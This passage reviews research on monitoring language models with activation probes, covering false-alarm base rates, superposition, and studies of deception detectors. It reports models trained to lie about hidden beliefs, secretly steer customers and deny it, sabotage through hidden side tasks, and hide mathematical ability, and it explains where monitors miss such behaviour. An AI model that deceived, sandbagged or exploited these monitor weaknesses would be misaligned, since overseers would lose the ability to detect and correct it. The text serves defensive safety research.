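A successful probe shows that some information is present in the activations, but not that later layers use it. An untrained random layer makes every pairwise AND readable, although nothing depends on any of them. In trained models, some prominent directions seem to have little effect. Shi and colleagues describe one language model in which the direction with the most variance at one site had no measurable effect after the first token. An autoencoder had still assigned 593 latents to it.

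Small components of an activation can affect a model's output much more than their size suggests. In one experiment, researchers split vectors for single concepts into a part to which the model's output was sensitive and a remainder. The sensitive part held 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept's vector brought that other concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. A monitor based on the largest components of the activations could therefore miss the part that controls the behaviour.

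Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how easily a probe can measure something other than its label suggests. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it gave every rival a false answer, then fitted two linear probes for the true bit to the same layer:

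| Trials used to train the probe | AUROC for the true bit when the model lies |
|---|---|
| allies only | 0.006 |
| allies and rivals | 1.000 |

With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe for either one fits the training data equally well. With a rival they are opposites, and a probe that follows the answer ranks almost every case backwards. Someone who saw only the score of 0.006 might conclude that the model had hidden or erased the true bit, although a linear probe could still read it perfectly. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, but that hardly explains a reversal this complete.

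Testing the probe on additional honest answers would not reveal the problem. In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes on the same prompt with Llama 3.1 8B. Both were perfect on new ally trials, but on rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other had 0.986.

The prompt states the secret bit, so the good probe may simply read a copy of the input that the model ignores when it chooses its answer. Testing this would require changing the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the answer changes, which Jayabahu did not do. A monitor can work with information that the model doesn't use, as long as that information correlates with the behaviour, but there is less reason to expect such a monitor to work in new situations.

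### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a behaviour occurs on one input in 100,000, and a monitor detects 99% of cases but also flags 0.1% of harmless inputs. Over ten million inputs, the monitor would catch 99 of the 100 cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 100 would be correct.

Raising the threshold improves this ratio but misses more cases. If the scores of harmful and harmless inputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, their averages in this example are 5.4 standard deviations apart. Different thresholds then give these results:

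| False alarms among harmless inputs | Cases detected | True alerts among all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 96% | 9% |
| 0.001% | 88% | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 75% | 88% |

The monitor in this example is very good, with an AUROC of 0.99994. Under the same assumptions, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.98 would detect only 43% of cases at a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless inputs.

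The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per token or per text. If a monitor scores each token in a 1,000-token text and raises an alert when any score is too high, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token means that 63% of harmless texts trigger an alert, assuming errors are independent across tokens.

A second check can remove most of the false alerts. The first monitor flags only about one input in 1,000, so a slower method that uses more compute can examine every flagged input. If this method has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 98 true alerts and 10 false ones remain. However, both methods may be wrong about the same texts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that deception probes often flag fiction and role-play, which could also confuse a second monitor.

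Very low false-alarm rates are hard to measure. If a monitor raises no false alarms on N harmless inputs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/N. Confirming a rate below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 harmless inputs. The larger of the two agent tests in *Telling FIBS* has 3,140 episodes, and the many steps within each episode are far from independent.

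The number of positive examples needed to train a probe is surprisingly small, at least for random directions. Take the average activation over n positive examples and subtract the average over many negative ones. This leaves the feature's direction plus noise from the other active features, with a squared length of about k/n. The cosine between the estimated and the true direction is then

1/√(1 + k/n)

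With 50 active features, 28 examples give a cosine of 0.6. In 4,096 dimensions, this lowers the separation from 9 to 5.4 standard deviations, which is just enough for the monitor in the example. Someone would have to search about 2.8 million inputs to find 28 examples, and recognise them.

The calculation also assumes that the examples have nothing else in common. If all 28 come from fictional stories and the negative examples do not, averaging won't remove the feature for fiction, and the probe will give it as much weight as the behaviour. An innocent story then scores as high as a real case outside fiction. Examples that researchers create are likely to share an unrelated feature like this.

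### How probes for deception have performed

Most studies create the deception they want to detect. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues supplied the same simple factual statements as the model's responses under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one. They trained a linear probe on one layer to tell the two apart. To keep the probe from learning whether a statement was true, they left out its last five tokens, so the model had read "The blue whale is the" but not the rest. They then tested the probe on invented scenarios in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed in a safety test, and reported AUROCs of 0.96 or more.

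They also reported detecting at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reproduced the method in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe averages its scores over a whole response. With a corrected threshold, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

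Natarajan and colleagues applied the same design to Gemma 2 9B, using ten sets of deceptive and honest answers prompted by scenarios and instructions. The average AUROC was 0.689. It was highest, at 0.984, in a game where the model had explicit instructions to lie, and lowest, at 0.374, on questions where the model knew the answer but was under pressure to misstate it. The wording of the two instructions used for training explained 71% of the differences between probes, and the choice among three layers only 3%. Choosing the best wording for each test set after the fact raised the average to 0.797. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on examples from the test sets themselves, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A linear probe could therefore detect the deception on nearly every set, but the general-purpose probe used the wrong direction.

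Natarajan and colleagues recommend building separate probes for different kinds of deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) takes a similar approach for agents that use tools, with separate targets for falsification, concealment and equivocation.

Cooney and colleagues also tested lies that came from training instead of a prompt. They fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden belief or behaviour and to deny it when asked. One model, for example, reasoned privately that the user was a woman and chose French word endings accordingly, but told the user that it had no information about gender. The table gives median results for lies prompted in the original models and for the trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5:

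| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear probe of the 2025 design | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| yes/no answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes rank the trained lies equally well but differ in balanced accuracy, so part of the failure comes from thresholds that do not carry over from ordinary text. A language model that read the private reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the comparison favours it because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

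Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did much better on largely the same kind of lie. They trained the probes on 163,016 conversations, and in most of these the model's last statement either contradicts or is consistent with something earlier in the conversation. To score a response, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's readings for the answers "Yes" and "No". They tested eight models trained to have hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that hid its mathematical ability.

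The follow-up question itself partly explains those results. The relative probability the model gives "Yes" and "No", which anyone with access to its output probabilities can measure, had a median AUROC of 0.913 on these eight models. One of the two probe designs that combine information across layers and tokens had a median of 0.908, so reading the activations added little in this test.

To study sabotage, Hollinsworth and colleagues instructed agents to pursue a hidden side task alongside their normal work. Their best probes detected the harmful steps with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions. On one large model, with false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, one probe design caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a strong text monitor. They set the thresholds on the test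 data, so a deployed monitor might not match this result.

Political censorship is the closest thing to spontaneous deception in these studies. Models from Chinese developers sometimes give false answers to sensitive questions without being told to in the prompt. On every model but the smallest, all four kinds of probe separated these answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues used only clear cases, and the behaviour is common enough to supply at least 100 examples of each kind of answer per model.

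One of their trained models secretly steered customers on a paid plan towards a fictional cloud company and denied doing so, but behaved normally towards users of the free plan. The probe caught 94% of the false denials on the paid plan, with 2% false alarms, but flagged only 2% of the same denials on the free plan. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the hidden goal on the free plan, so this need not count as an error by the probe. Even so, an audit that used only the free plan would have missed the goal.

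It is also unclear which of these cases are the kind of deception that worries safety researchers. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that researchers have no examples they can label this way confidently enough to test a detector. A model trained to lie after a trigger may be responding by reflex. A model in an invented scenario may be playing a role, and some prompts seem to change what the model takes to be true, which would make its false answer sincere. Labels can also be wrong. When Cooney and colleagues checked one published set of answers, their automated reviewer disagreed with 34% of the labels on the supposed lies.

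### The signal that later layers need

There is a good argument that superposition can't hide a harmful computation completely. If a circuit changes what the model does, later layers must be able to detect that it has run. They read the same activations as a monitor, with the same interference, and most begin with a linear readout. A monitor at the right layer with the right weights could therefore read the signal as reliably as the model does. If the model combines many weak signals, the monitor can do the same. The probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained on the test sets support this argument, as does Jayabahu's perfect probe.

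The argument guarantees that some readout exists, but the right weights are hard to find. In practice people find them by training on examples, and there are no examples of a behaviour that nobody has seen. One could instead inspect every direction that a later layer reads, but an MLP layer with 16,384 neurons has 16,384 such directions, and a neuron's input may mix a weak signal from the rare circuit with much stronger ordinary signals.

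Later layers also need information only about what to write, not why. A model that lies automatically may have no feature for deception. It might have only a feature that suppresses the true answer, and that feature could also be active when the model writes fiction or keeps a password confidential. Even a monitor that read the feature perfectly could not distinguish the lie from the harmless cases without other information, such as whether the user asked for a story. The model has no particular need to combine that information with the suppression feature.

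The signal also exists only once the circuit has started to run, so a monitor can stop an action but can't certify in advance that a model will never take it. If the signal appears only in the last few layers, there may be little time between the alert and the output, which matters more for a single harmful answer than for a long task.

Researchers have observed several of the failures described here in trained models: incomplete dictionaries, silent latents, probes that follow the wrong property, and detectors that work on lies a model was prompted to tell but not on lies it was trained to tell. Training data, labels and thresholds explain many of these failures without superposition. Nobody in these studies traced a missed case of deception to interference between features or found a rare deceptive circuit that had arisen by itself. So far, only theory supports the idea that superposition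 could hide such a circuit.

The theory predicts that if interference causes a probe to miss cases, the probe will miss more of them on inputs with more active features and in narrower models, with the behaviour held fixed. In experiments by Hollinsworth and colleagues, probes scored far lower on the smallest model of each family. But this may also be because small models represent truth less accurately, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.
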